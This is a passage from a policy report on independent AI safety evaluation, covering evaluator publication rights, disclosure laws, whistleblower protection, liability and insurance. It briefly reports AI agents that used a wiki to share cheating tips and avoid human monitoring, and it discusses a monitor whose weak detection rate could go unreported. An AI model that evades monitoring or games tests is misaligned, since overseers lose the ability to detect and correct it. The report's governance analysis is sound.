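Developers also keep some control over what evaluators publish. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or dangerous to security. Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. OpenAI has accepted a similar limit in its agreement with Apollo, though it can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion.

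Another restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it could also keep an important finding private if an engineer mentions a failed test that left no accessible record.

However, Apollo is allowed to say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions. That right makes OpenAI's silence easier to interpret than silence in Dye's model. If Apollo reports that OpenAI refused to confirm something about a particular test, readers at least know there was something to confirm.

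Charnock and colleagues discuss a more drastic option, an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings and publish only the purpose and dates of the review. They acknowledge that this would make companies more willing to take part. But a company would benefit most from the clause when the evaluator had found something serious. They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and saying whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

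### How access can replace money as a source of pressure

Even a developer that pays an evaluator nothing can put the evaluator's income at risk, because the developer controls access to its unreleased models. Suppose a charity gives organisations like METR $5 million a year because they can examine such models. An organisation that publishes a harsh report and loses its access may then lose the charity's money too.

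Developers can affect what the public learns by choosing their evaluators, even if no evaluator softens a report. Suppose ten evaluators are equally honest, but five use stricter tests. If developers invite back only those whose last report they liked, the five with less strict tests will gradually do most of the evaluations. Charnock and colleagues warn that when reviews have no fixed schedule, developers may also request them when they expect a good result.

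Evaluators might also hope to work for the developer later, or grow close to the staff they see every day. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and requiring a waiting period before they can join a company they have assessed. But each new evaluator would have to learn the systems, and the waiting period could deter some of the few people with the right skills.

Regulators in other industries reduce the pressure by not letting companies decide whether to admit inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, so an owner who dislikes the last report can't respond by keeping inspectors out. An AI law could similarly guarantee access for an evaluator chosen by a public body.

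Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) points out that access is of limited use if nobody acts on the findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns first to a named executive, then to the board, and then to a government body if the company still doesn't respond. Evidence from Gujarat offers some support for the last step, since factories there reduced pollution mainly where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

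### What must companies disclose by law?

California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report some safety information. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What developers must report | Who must hear, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Incidents: the state's emergency office within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Assessments: the public when a model is released; the emergency office, normally every three months, for internal use | $1 million per violation |
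| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents and a published safety framework | State officials within 72 hours of an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with duties since August 2025 and fines possible since August 2026 | Serious incidents; under the EU's code of practice, also a report on each model's risks and tests | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days of an incident under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

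California's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's duties cover general-purpose models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and it asks them to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

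The penalties differ greatly in size. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. At that rate, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. California's law may still deter companies through bad publicity, but its fines are small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

The public can see little of how companies have used these reporting channels. California keeps incident reports confidential, and its first anonymised annual summary isn't due until 2027. The European Commission has also said little about OpenAI's report on the wiki incident. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this.

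### Findings that cause no incident

The laws are weakest when a company discovers a danger before it causes harm. The EU Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of California's categories also require actual harm. A test showing that a model would help someone attack a power station is therefore not an incident under either definition.

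California makes one exception, requiring developers to report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring even if nobody is hurt. The requirement applies only if the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The agents that used the German wiki avoided human monitoring, but a company could argue that sharing cheating tips did not make a catastrophe more likely.

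Required risk assessments can bring out some withheld findings. If a large developer's tests reveal a catastrophic risk before release, its published summary should reflect that. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, which might apply to a company that reported only its reassuring tests. But the company still chooses most of the tests and writes the summary, and it can redact trade secrets.

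A failed safety method can easily fall outside all these duties. If the six researchers in the invented monitor example worked for a small non-profit, California's reporting rules would not apply to them. A large company that built the same monitor might mention the 58% detection rate if it relied on the monitor to protect a released model. If it had abandoned the monitor, it would probably not have to tell anyone, and another team could repeat the mistake.

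NASA collects confidential reports of aviation near misses from pilots and others, and American regulators generally waive penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar voluntary database for AI, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. To include failed methods, the database would have to accept reports of tests as well as near misses.

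### Can staff report what the company won't?

California's law protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who have the power to act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

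The protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an alarming result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The AI law also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people staff can safely report to, which is a serious omission given the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October. Evaluators aren't employees of the developer, so they need protection in their own contracts.

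New York's AI law relies on the state's general protections for whistleblowers. Since August 2026, the EU has specifically protected people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of the AI Act. But the EU protection covers only reports of suspected breaches of the law. Someone who reveals that a safety method failed may not be protected if no rule required the company to disclose the failure.

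### How liability can discourage testing

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers and fix them. Liability can have the opposite effect if the company pays much more when its records show that it knew about a danger.

Suppose a company suspects a flaw that it could confirm cheaply and fix for $50 million. If it does nothing, the flaw has a 5% chance of causing an accident that does $2 billion of harm. If the company never confirmed the flaw, victims struggle to prove fault and can win only $200 million. If its records show that it knew, they win $600 million.

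| What the company does | Expected cost if damages depend on what it knew | Expected cost if it must pay for all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $10 million | $100 million |
| Tests and ignores the flaw | $30 million | $100 million |
| Tests and fixes the flaw | $50 million | $50 million |

In the middle column, the company saves money by not testing, while in the last column it does best by finding and fixing the flaw. Making companies pay regardless of what they knew therefore removes the advantage of ignorance, but only if they can afford the damages. Courts can also treat a failure to run standard tests as negligence, which would raise the cost of not testing, though this is harder in a field with few agreed standards.

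The same fear can make companies reluctant to write things down or show them to evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that once a company has shared incident reports, a court may order it to hand them over. In 2020, for example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a consultant's report on a data breach, even though its lawyers had arranged the investigation. Other companies could respond by asking consultants for fewer written conclusions.

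Amodei's redaction terms may also let a company that investigates a failure through its lawyers call the results privileged and keep them out of an evaluator's report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for good-faith safety research and audits that still lets victims claim compensation. The law could, for example, bar plaintiffs from using a promptly reported test as evidence of fault but keep the company liable for any harm that followed.

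These arguments predict how companies will behave, but they don't show how many AI safety tests liability has prevented. Anthropic's disclosures about its models' failures show that legal risk doesn't always stop companies from reporting them.

### Will insurers ask for the results?

An insurer can lose money if a policyholder hides a danger, so it has a reason to ask for test results. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require evaluations, use the scores to set prices and demand a technical investigation before paying a major claim. Many of them work for insurers or related companies that could profit from a market for such insurance, but they reason much as a funder who pays for safety checks would.

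Most insurers aren't yet doing this. According to Trout and colleagues, most AI risk falls under "silent coverage", meaning ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. An insurer that hasn't noticed it covers a risk won't ask about it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses instead, which removes their financial reason to investigate.

Basing premiums on test scores would also recreate the problem with milestones. A company that could lower its premium by reporting the monitor's 94% would have a reason to omit the 58%. Insurers could run or commission the tests themselves, and they can often refuse to pay when a policyholder has concealed something important. But a refusal comes after the accident and may leave victims uncompensated.

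Insurers have the least influence over AI developers, the companies that know most about the models. Three providers supply over 80% of the AI models that businesses deploy, so one hidden flaw could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses until they can insure them. While the losses are excluded, a business's insurer has little reason to press OpenAI or Anthropic for unpublished test results. For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers. It would have a stronger reason to press for those results, since each developer would share the cost of a danger that another had hidden.
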